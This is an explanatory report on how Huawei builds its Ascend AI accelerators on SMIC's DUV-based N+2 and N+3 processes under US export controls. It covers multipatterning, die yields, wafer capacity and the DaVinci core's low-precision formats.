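# How Huawei and other Chinese designers build AI accelerators on older process nodes

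## What sets an AI chip's speed, and what export controls took away

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for neural network arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The American company Nvidia leads the market. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, sells a rival line named Ascend and calls each chip a neural processing unit (NPU). Other Chinese firms with their own accelerators include Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba.

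Since 2019 the US government has cut off Huawei, and later much of China's chip industry, from the best chip factories, the machines used in those factories and the fastest memory. Chinese designers have recovered only part of the lost speed by changing the layout of their chips, putting more silicon in each package, using domestically made memory and networking thousands of chips together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

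### The parts of a chip

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints the same circuit many times on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A package is the finished device, which holds one or more dies, usually with memory, and connects them to the circuit board. People use "chip" loosely for either a die or a package, so a figure "per chip" can mean per die or per package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, counts as one chip but contains two large compute dies and eight stacks of memory.

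That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and sits right beside the compute die. Thousands of fine wires connect the two through an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with copper wiring and no transistors. Memory elsewhere on the circuit board has far fewer and longer wires, so it delivers much less data per second.

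A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Labels such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" no longer correspond to any length on the chip. Each new node mainly increases transistor density, measured in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), and reduces the energy each transistor needs to switch. Foundries print chip patterns with light. The leading foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for its finest layers. China can buy only deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns in one exposure, so its leading foundry, SMIC, has had to use those to reach the 7 nm to 5 nm class.

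### From transistors to a working system

The speed of an AI computer is a product of factors, and it helps to write them out:

- arithmetic units = transistor density × logic area × share of area spent on arithmetic
- peak speed = arithmetic units × clock × operations per cycle at a given number format
- realised speed = peak speed × utilisation
- system speed = realised speed × number of chips × scaling efficiency

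The formula for arithmetic units is shorthand, because density times area gives the number of transistors, and the number of units also depends on how many transistors each one takes. The clock is the number of cycles per second. The number format is how many bits the chip uses for each number, which is 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the same hardware can process more of them per cycle, so a peak speed means little without its format. Peak speed is usually given in PFLOPS, where one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

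Huawei sells the Ascend 950 with 28, 32 or 36 working cores, rated at 0.425, 0.486 and 0.547 PFLOPS respectively in FP16, according to Huawei specifications collected by Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such hardware. All three versions deliver a little over 15 trillion operations per second per core, so speed rises in proportion to the number of cores, and the clock is evidently the same in each.

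Changing the number format has a larger effect. The 36-core version goes from 0.547 PFLOPS at FP16 to 1.034 at FP8 and 2.007 at FP4. Each step is slightly less than a doubling because the totals combine the Cube cores, which multiply matrices and do double their rate, with the Vector cores, which handle the remaining arithmetic. The figures fit almost exactly if the Cube cores supply 0.487 PFLOPS at FP16 and the Vector cores add a constant 0.06. The gain comes entirely from using shorter numbers, with no added transistors, and is useful only if the model still works at 4 bits.

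A chip reaches its peak speed only if data always arrives in time, and often it does not. The 950DT, the variant of the Ascend 950 with the faster memory, can read 4 terabytes per second and has a peak speed of 1.034 PFLOPS at FP8, so it must perform about 260 operations on every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. The number of operations per byte depends on the job. When a language model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it processes many words together and uses each of its stored numbers for all of them. When it writes the answer, a stage called decode, it produces one word fragment at a time. With a single user, the chip uses each 8-bit number for one multiplication and one addition before it needs the next number. That is two operations per byte, which limits the chip to less than 1 per cent of its peak speed. Operators raise that share by serving many users at once,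 but memory bandwidth usually remains the limit on decode. Utilisation also depends on software, which determines how the work is divided and whether data moves while the chip computes.

A cluster's speed also depends on how well its chips work together. Huawei rates its Atlas 950 supernode, a machine of up to 8,192 accelerators on one fast network, at 8,000 PFLOPS at FP8. That figure is one chip's peak multiplied by 8,192, which assumes 100 per cent utilisation and scaling efficiency. Real clusters fall well short of that. According to Huawei's account of its September 2026 conference, in Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in very large clusters of conventional servers. If none of that time overlapped with computation, the chips would be computing for less than 60 per cent of the run. Engineers often summarise a training run by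 its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' combined peak that went into the model's arithmetic. MFU combines utilisation and scaling efficiency, so a low value does not show whether memory, software or the network is the cause.

The foundry almost entirely determines transistor density. Epoch AI gives 113 million transistors per mm² for SMIC's best process in mass production and about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, roughly twice as many. The foundry also strongly affects clock speed, because transistors that need more energy per switch reach the chip's power limit at a lower frequency. Logic area depends on both the designer and the foundry. A designer can ask for several dies in a package or for a bigger die, up to the printing equipment's limit of about 850 mm², but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The number of chips depends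 on the foundry's capacity and yield (the share of dies that work) and on the supply of memory.

The designer mostly controls the other factors: the share of chip area used for arithmetic, the number formats, the network and the software. Utilisation is only partly under the designer's control, because a chip can be designed for fast memory that the designer is then unable to buy.

### What each control removed

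The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, keeps a register called the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation anything that falls under US export rules. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States from 16 May 2019, including HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips. The bureau would refuse licence requests by default. Huawei lost normal access to American components and chip-design software, but it could still have its chips made in Taiwan, because chips made there generally fell outside the rules unless they contained enough controlled American content. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, which Huawei launched that year, on a 7 nm-class process with EUV, according to Lockwood.

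A year later the US government restricted Huawei's access to foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), in force from 15 May 2020, extended US jurisdiction to chips made in foreign factories. A factory needed a US licence to deliver a chip designed by Huawei or a listed affiliate if any equipment essential to making it was a product of specified American technology. Essential equipment included testing machines, a definition so wide that no advanced foundry could avoid American tools. Factories could still ship chips already in production until 14 September 2020, when TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) amended the rule again and withdrew a temporary licence that had allowed some dealings with Huawei.

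This control did the most to limit Huawei's transistor density, at least on paper, but some TSMC silicon still reached Huawei. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, that found compute dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Lockwood lists SMIC as the maker of the compute dies. Both sources could be right if they describe different batches.

The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 applied to all of China. The 2022 rule required licences for accelerators that exceeded a threshold of arithmetic speed and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links. The 2023 rule covered those versions too, because it dropped the link condition and added a test of performance per unit of chip area. The two rules also restricted tools, parts and help from American engineers for Chinese factories that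 make logic chips of the 16/14 nm class or finer. These equipment restrictions mattered more to Huawei because it had only a domestic foundry left, and that foundry now could not freely buy the machines it needed to improve.

The December 2024 package extended US export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the package as closing gaps in the 2022 and 2023 rules. Besides HBM, it restricted 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three software tools, and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List. The law firm Thompson Hine points out that the HBM controls cover foreign-made memory as well as American. That was essential to their effect, because two of the three big suppliers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean. The controls took effect on 2 December, and companies had until the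 end of the month to comply with most of them, according to a bureau bulletin, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). By then Chinese firms had stockpiled millions of stacks. Once the stockpile is gone, the loss of foreign HBM lowers utilisation if the designer substitutes slower memory, and the number of chips if there is no substitute.

In 2026 Washington relaxed one part of these controls, the restrictions on selling finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), effective 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a chip from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell, and for equivalent or weaker products. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing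 performance is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by bits per operation. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the fastest Ascend 950 about 8,750, so the rule allows the sale of chips that score well above anything Huawei makes.

The conditions are still strict. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to US customers, must certify that American buyers will not have to wait, and must have a US laboratory test each shipment. JD Supra, a legal publisher, traces the rule to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that such sales could go ahead in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government.

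In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government was also restricting imports. It let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and under its own import licences. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 units, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

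Nvidia disclosed in November that it had again stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, and it left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). A lack of US approval was evidently not the cause. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licence records, released by a House committee that month, for Nvidia and AMD chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026 and labelled "Approved, not shipped". If most of those chips are H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, the licences cover about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

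None of this gave Huawei back anything it had lost as a chip designer. The January rule concerns finished processors, and the restrictions on foundries, equipment and HBM remain.

### Huawei's strategy and the Ascend roadmap

At Huawei's annual conference in September 2025, its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, repeated five points from the year before. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, expects mainland China to lag in process nodes for "a relatively long time" and concludes that a lasting supply of computing power has to come from nodes that are "practically available". Huawei's strategy is therefore a new computing architecture built around supernodes, which it sells as SuperPoDs, and clusters of them. In terms of the formulas above, Huawei accepts a low transistor density and works on nearly everything else. Xu also promised a new Ascend generation every year, each with double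 the computing power of the last. This schedule is partly a sales pitch, and its later entries are targets.

Huawei has since brought the Ascend 960 forward. In 2025 Xu gave a single date for it, the fourth quarter of 2027. On 17 September 2026 another rotating chairman, David Wang, split the generation into two chips and moved both earlier, the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third, as AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported. The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than first planned, and one quarter after the 950DT if both keep to schedule. The Chinese text in Caijing uses the word "ready" (就绪) for those dates, which need not mean available in volume.

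The dates for the older chips are less complete. Xu's speech gives no launch date for the 910B but mentions work to support customers on that chip from January 2025. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) cites a Chinese report that mass production of the 910C began in the first quarter of 2025. The 950PR reached the market in March 2026 inside an accelerator card, the Atlas 350.

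| Chip | Date in the September 2025 roadmap | Actual date, or plan as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | – | 2019 |
| Ascend 910B | – | No launch date given; in use by January 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | – | Q1 2025 (mass production) |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 20 March 2026 (Atlas 350 card) |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | Q4 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 (as "Ascend 960") | Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 (as "Ascend 960") | Q3 2027 |
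| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | – | 2029 |

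## What SMIC can manufacture without EUV

The tightest wires in SMIC's newest chips repeat every 32.5 nm, but its best machines cannot print lines much closer together than 80 nm in one exposure. SMIC therefore forms the pattern in several passes, a technique called multipatterning, and has reached about the transistor density of TSMC's 6 nm process. Each extra pass takes machine time, adds alignment errors and spoils more dies, especially large ones like those in AI accelerators.

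### Printing lines finer than one exposure allows

Engineers measure fineness by pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The smallest pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is:

smallest pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and it is 1.35 in the best DUV machines, which fill the space between lens and wafer with water. The factor k depends on the mask and the lighting and cannot go below 0.25. A factory that lowers k to 0.28 can print a pitch of 80 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so an EUV machine can print a pitch less than half as large in one exposure.

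To halve the pitch, SMIC uses self-aligned double patterning:

1. The DUV machine prints lines at a pitch it can manage, say 80 nm, and the factory etches them into a temporary layer.
2. A second machine coats the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching step strips the film from all the flat surfaces and leaves it only on the side walls of the lines.
4. The factory removes the original lines. Two side walls remain for each one, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
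5. A last etching step copies the side walls into the layer underneath.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 halves the pitch again, which is called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found signs of both methods when their team at the research firm SemiAnalysis cut open a Kirin 9030, a Huawei smartphone processor that SMIC makes on N+3. The fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors, have a pitch of about 32 nm, and the team traced them to a pattern printed at a pitch of 128 nm. The lowest wiring layer, at 32.5 nm, also fits quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, fit double patterning. Several higher layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, which a single exposure can print.

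These steps produce only long, unbroken, parallel lines. A circuit requires breaks in those lines, so the factory has to expose the wafer again to cut them. Where the cuts are too close together for one mask, the factory has to use two or more.

Each pass sends the wafer back through coating, etching and cleaning machines, and each cut sends it back through the DUV machine. These repeated steps take time, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers a month. This hurts SMIC more than most chipmakers because it cannot freely buy replacements.

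Alignment also gets harder. The side walls are self-aligned, but every cut has to land on the right line, and in N+3's lowest layer the wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide with gaps of only about 10 nm. A 2 nm error uses up a fifth of the gap. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* describes how this problem, called edge placement error, becomes more acute as multipatterning gets more aggressive.

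Any step can drop a particle on the wafer or etch a line too thin, so a process with more steps leaves more defects per square centimetre.

### How dense N+2, N+3 and N+4 are

SMIC's N+2 process reached the public in late 2023 in a Kirin phone chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established from a separate teardown that the later Kirin 9030 uses N+3. No laboratory has yet found N+4 in a product.

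Ahmad and Wagner calculate transistor density from the sizes of two standard circuit blocks, a simple logic gate (weighted 60 per cent) and a storage circuit called a flip-flop (40 per cent). These blocks sit in rows of fixed height, and their widths are multiples of the spacing between transistor gates, called the gate pitch. Density therefore rises as the product of row height and gate pitch falls. This rule reproduces all three of their densities for N6, N+3 and N+4, and gives about 93 MTr/mm² when applied to N+2's dimensions.

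| Process | Row height × gate pitch | Density (MTr/mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 × 63 nm | about 93 | Calculated from dimensions |
| TSMC N6 | 240 × 57 nm | 107.7 | Teardown |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 × 57 nm | 113.4 | Teardown |
| SMIC N+4 | 198 × 54 nm | 137.8 | Projection |
| TSMC N3P | – | about 224 | Epoch AI |

Based on these dimensions, a circuit should take up 18 per cent less area on N+3 than on N+2. The actual reductions in the Kirin chips were similar, at about 19 per cent for the cache memory and about 22 per cent for a processor core whose design hardly changed between the two generations. Some of the core's reduction probably came from better layout.

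Epoch AI's figures of 113 for N+3 and 137 for N+4 match the teardown too closely to count as independent confirmation. The N+3 figure is more reliable because it rests on measurements of a chip on sale, while the N+4 figure is Ahmad and Wagner's estimate for what they call a theoretical N+4, based on the options SMIC still has.

SMIC's N+3 is denser than N6 partly because of finer wiring and partly because of layout. For example, N+3 shortens the rows by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, rather than off to one side as N6 does. According to Wccftech, TechInsights found little improvement in the basic transistor dimensions and attributes the density gain mainly to the wiring, whereas Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch 9.5 per cent tighter than N+2's. The two laboratories agree that the wiring has become much harder to make.

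They also help explain why N+3 is called both "7 nm" and "5 nm". It belongs to the 7 nm class by descent. TechInsights calls it a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7 nm technology and finds it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. People who call it 5 nm are usually counting generations, since it follows a 7 nm process, or looking at its tightest wires. Those wires, at 32.5 nm, are finer than the 36 nm ones in Intel's current laptop chips, which use the far more advanced 18A process, but they only connect transistors inside a block and are a poor guide to the rest of the chip. N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6 and about 18 per cent less dense than its N5, so "6 nm class" would be the fairest label, though hardly anyone uses it.

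Density is also a poor guide to energy efficiency. The Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small efficiency cores does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt. Huawei's core designs explain part of the gap, but Apple also uses newer TSMC processes, whose transistors run faster at a given voltage. That advantage matters even more in an accelerator than in a phone, because an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units running under a fixed power limit.

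Moving to N+4 would be harder than the previous step. SMIC would have to remove one of the five wiring tracks in each row, bring the gates closer together and move at least one more wiring layer from double to quadruple patterning. Intel reached the same gate pitch without EUV, so each change is plausible by itself, but Ahmad and Wagner expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error. Epoch AI expects N+4 to appear in the Ascend 970 in late 2028. N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's N5, which Huawei was using in 2020 before it lost access to TSMC. By late 2028, TSMC plans to be making its 1.6 nm-class A16, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of roughly two to one.

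### Why large dies fail

A single defect in the wrong place can ruin a die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none at all is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A die twice as large has to escape twice as many defects, so its yield is the square of the smaller die's yield.

Epoch AI estimates that the two compute dies in the Ascend 910C are about 665 mm² each and the two in the Ascend 950 about 400 mm² each. At an illustrative density of 0.2 defects per cm², the larger die would average 1.33 defects and the smaller 0.8, so about 26 per cent of the larger dies and 45 per cent of the smaller would have no defects. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller, which would yield about 21 good larger dies or 64 good smaller ones. Measured by area, the smaller dies would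 provide about 1.8 times as much working silicon per wafer.

Smaller dies help more when the process is worse. At 0.1 defects per cm², shrinking a die from 665 to 400 mm² raises the yield from 51 to 67 per cent. At 0.26, it nearly doubles the yield, from 18 to 35 per cent. The 0.26 figure follows from an example by Epoch AI, which assumes that 70 per cent of 137 mm² phone chips work and finds that only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would. This is probably why Huawei shrank its dies, even though each package then holds less silicon. Real defects tend to cluster, so more large dies work than the formula predicts, but the trend is the same.

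SMIC does not publish its yields, and the available figures are second-hand. Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) and TrendForce's *Huawei Set to Mass-Produce Ascend 910C AI Chips by Early 2025* (2024) repeat a Reuters report. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites the Financial Times. The Morgan Stanley forecast comes from Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which took it from a snippet on social media. The last column of the table gives the defect density each yield would imply for a 665 mm² die.

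| Date | Origin | Product | Yield | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Reuters | Ascend 910C | about 20% | 0.24 |
| November 2024 | Unnamed, via Trivium China | Ascend 910B | 50% | 0.10 |
| February 2025 | Financial Times | Latest Ascend chips | nearly 40% | 0.14 |
| 2025, forecast for year-end | Morgan Stanley | SMIC's AI chips | 30% | 0.18 |

These yield figures cannot all measure the same thing, and none of the reports defines the term. The Financial Times reported nearly 40 per cent for Huawei, up from 20 per cent a year before, with a target of 60 per cent, while Morgan Stanley expected 30 per cent ten months later. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two of the same die, so their yields should be close if both figures count dies. The figures would be consistent if the 20 per cent counted finished packages, in which both dies and the assembly have to work.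 If half of the dies work, both would work in 25 per cent of packages, before any losses in assembly.

Yields are lower on the newer processes. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) puts them at around 20 per cent for N+3 and N+4, which it attributes to the number of patterning steps. It gives no die size, and the N+4 figure almost certainly does not describe volume production. A 20 per cent yield on a 400 mm² die would mean 0.4 defects per cm², twice the illustrative value above. TrendForce considers N+2 the most stable advanced process in China, but large dies have low yields even on N+2. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of Cambricon's AI dies miss their targets.

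### Selling dies with faulty cores

An accelerator consists largely of identical cores, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip at a lower rating, a practice called binning. Only the 950DT version of Huawei's Ascend 950 is sold with all 36 cores working. Every 950PR has four or eight cores switched off.

For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose that each 400 mm² die has 18 cores covering half its area, and that there are again 0.2 defects per cm². If Huawei needed perfect dies, 45 per cent would pass. If it accepts up to two faulty cores per die, which leaves at least 32 working cores on a two-die chip, a die fails only when a defect hits the half without cores or, rarely, when three or more cores are faulty. The share of usable dies then rises to about 67 per cent. Chips with four cores turned off lose one ninth of their computing capacity.

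On those assumptions, fewer than 1 per cent of dies would have more than two faulty cores, so there would be little reason to offer a 28-core chip. Yet the first 950 product on sale, the Atlas 350 card, uses such a chip. The true defect density may be higher than 0.2, and some cores may work but miss their speed or power targets. Huawei may also switch off good cores to keep the card under its 600-watt limit or to offer a cheaper product. The specifications alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

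### Who made the dies in Huawei's chips

Most of the yield figures are for dies that SMIC was making or about to make, but the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 relied heavily on TSMC. The 910C teardown found TSMC dies, and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) states that every 910B and 910C sample obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained them.

Huawei got TSMC-made dies through Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, which ordered about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, count more than 2.9 million dies, or about $170 each. By their figures, the Ascends of 2024 and 2025 needed at most about 2.2 million dies, so the TSMC stock could have covered all of them, even with some losses in packaging. That would explain why laboratories kept finding TSMC silicon, but it does not prove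 that SMIC made none of the dies. *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, from Tom's Hardware, describes photographs of a 910B die, allegedly made by SMIC, with fewer cores than the original TSMC-made 910.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months. The Ascend 950 cannot use that stock because it has a new design with smaller dies. TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time* cites Nikkei's sources as saying that SMIC makes these dies on N+3, and Epoch AI assumes the same. The claim is likely but unconfirmed, since no laboratory appears to have published a teardown of a 950. If it is right, the 950 is the first Ascend generation whose supply depends on SMIC's yields from the start.

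### How many wafers SMIC can produce

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues estimated capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the estimate conservative. In February 2026 Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Patel and colleagues were forecasting what the installed machines could produce, while Nikkei's sources were reporting actual output. New lines take time to reach capacity, but that may not explain all of the difference.

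Huawei's accelerators need only a modest part of either figure. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to run 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips in 2025, mostly for Ascend. At 143 dies of 400 mm² per wafer and a yield of just 20 per cent, that would supply enough dies for 1.2 million two-die packages a year, slightly more than the number of 950s Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. This supports Patel and colleagues' view that memory limits Huawei more than SMIC does.

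Other designers have a harder time getting wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the foundry as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design. Phone processors are made on the same lines, and their small dies earn SMIC more per wafer while yields are low. TrendForce adds that SMIC has trouble importing equipment and spare parts, and that switching to Chinese-made tools is making its production lines less stable.

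SMIC's accounts show strong demand, but not which manufacturing processes it is for. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. Revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), the company's co-chief executive credits power, memory and controller chips, most of which don't need an advanced process.

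More of the growth may come from other factories. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction according to Ahmad and Wagner. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong has started production with Huawei's involvement. Huawei is also equipping factories of its own. Older DUV machines from the Dutch supplier ASML can handle 7 nm-class work, and Patel and colleagues noted in September 2025 that China could still buy them. Nikkei's sources describe a national aim of 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years, five times the output they reported in February, but China may not be able to get enough equipment to reach it.

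## The Ascend compute core and its low-precision formats

Huawei's chips have fewer transistors per square millimetre than Nvidia's, so Huawei has to get more arithmetic out of each transistor. It does this mainly by using a core with one dense block of multipliers and number formats as short as 4 bits.

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Huawei calls its core design DaVinci. It has a cube unit for matrices, a vector unit for operations such as normalisation and activation functions on rows of numbers, and a small scalar unit that runs the program and issues instructions to the others.

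In each cycle the cube unit multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices in FP16, which takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. It needs only 512 input numbers because it uses each one 16 times, and this reuse keeps the hardware compact. *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the cube unit of the original Ascend 910 takes up 1.9 mm² and delivers 8 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second), while the vector unit takes up 0.9 mm² and delivers 0.13 TFLOPS. It also reports that a DaVinci core did about 1.9 times as much FP16 arithmetic per square millimetre as a GPU core of the time with its own matrix unit, when scaled to the same 12 nm process.

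Suppose one core has to multiply two 256 × 256 matrices in FP16, each of which takes up 128 KB. With the buffer sizes of the 2019 core and the route in Huawei's *Basic Architecture*, the work goes like this:

1. A transfer engine copies both matrices from main memory into the L1 buffer, which holds 1 MB.
2. Another engine copies a 128 × 128 tile of each matrix into two 64 KB buffers, L0A and L0B, which feed the cube unit. Each has room for a second tile, so the next pair can load while the cube unit works on the current one.
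3. The cube unit multiplies the two tiles in 512 cycles and adds the result to a running total in a third buffer, L0C.
4. The core repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has processed eight pairs of tiles, which takes 4,096 cycles.
5. A unit called FixPipe takes the finished tiles from L0C, converts them to a shorter format if necessary, and writes them to L1 or main memory.

The arithmetic takes 4 microseconds at the 2019 chip's clock speed of about 1 GHz. The chip's 32 cores share 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so if every core fetched its own matrices from HBM, loading would take 7 microseconds and the cube units would be idle much of the time. Loading from the L2 cache, which all the cores share, takes only 2 microseconds.

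Software has to plan all of these transfers. Each engine and each arithmetic unit has its own queue of instructions, and the queues run in parallel. The program sets a flag when data is ready and makes the next unit wait for that flag. If a flag is missing, the cube unit may multiply half-loaded data, while too many flags make units wait unnecessarily. Huawei compiler engineers Tarasov, Trachino and colleagues (2026) concede in their talk *HIVM* that low-level programming of the chip is "a bit complicated". GPUs handle more of this coordination in hardware. Huawei's design needs less control circuitry but more work on CANN, its software stack.

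### What changed in the Ascend 950

In the 910B and 910C, Huawei put the cube and vector units in separate cores, which could pass data to each other only through main memory, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x*. This design suits language models badly because their attention step, which relates the words of a text to one another, goes from a matrix multiplication to vector work and back to a matrix multiplication. The L2 cache catches some of that traffic, but the data still has to leave the core and return. In the 950, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x*, results can go directly from L0C to the vector core's buffer and from there back to L1.

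The 950 also has more vector capacity. Short number formats speed up only the cube unit, so vector work takes up a growing share of the time. In the 2019 core, the cube unit did 32 times as much FP16 arithmetic per cycle as the vector unit. The 910B gained a second vector unit per core, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The speeds that Lockwood lists for the 950 imply a ratio of 8 to 1 at FP16, rising to 32 to 1 when the cube units run at 4 bits. The new vector units can also keep intermediate results in registers, whereas the old ones wrote them to a buffer after every operation.

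Earlier vector units supported only SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), which applies one instruction to a row of neighbouring numbers. SIMD is less suited to scattered data, such as the table entries that a recommendation system looks up for each user, than to regular data. The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which many small threads each calculate their own memory addresses. Each vector core holds up to 2,048 threads, and four hardware schedulers switch to other threads while some wait for memory. GPU programmers already write code this way, which is probably part of what Xu meant by calling the new design "more user-friendly".

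Reading scattered data also wasted memory bandwidth. The previous generation read memory 512 bytes at a time, so a program that needed only 128 bytes from one place threw away three quarters of what it fetched. The 950 reads 128 bytes at a time. Ordinary matrix multiplication gains little from this change because it reads long, unbroken stretches of memory.

Both compute dies share a 128 MB L2 cache, so one die can use data the other has fetched without reading it from HBM again. The cache, up from 32 MB in the 2019 chip, can hold an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in FP16, which helps in training and prefill, where many cores reuse the same numbers. It helps much less in decode, because a large model takes up tens of gigabytes and does not fit.

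### Why half the bits give twice the speed

The cube unit works like 256 small processing elements, one for each number in the 16 × 16 result. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that each element has a 256-bit input. It fits 16 numbers of 16 bits, 32 of 8 bits or 64 of 4 bits, so halving the bits per number doubles the multiplications per cycle without widening the input.

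Two FP8 multipliers also take far less room than one FP16 multiplier, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. FP16 has 11 significant binary digits, so each multiplication needs about 121 one-bit products. The more precise version of FP8 has 4 digits and needs 16. The adders and wiring shrink less, so designers usually settle for doubling the throughput.

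Huawei's ratings for the full 36-core 950DT fit this pattern if the clock is 1.65 GHz. The middle columns of the table are calculated on that basis. The last column gives Huawei's figures, which also count the vector units.

| Format | Multiplications per element per cycle | Cube units (TFLOPS) | Whole chip (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, BF16 | 16 | 487 | 547 |
| FP8, MXFP8, HiF8 | 32 | 973 | 1,034 |
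| MXFP4 | 64 | 1,946 | 2,007 |

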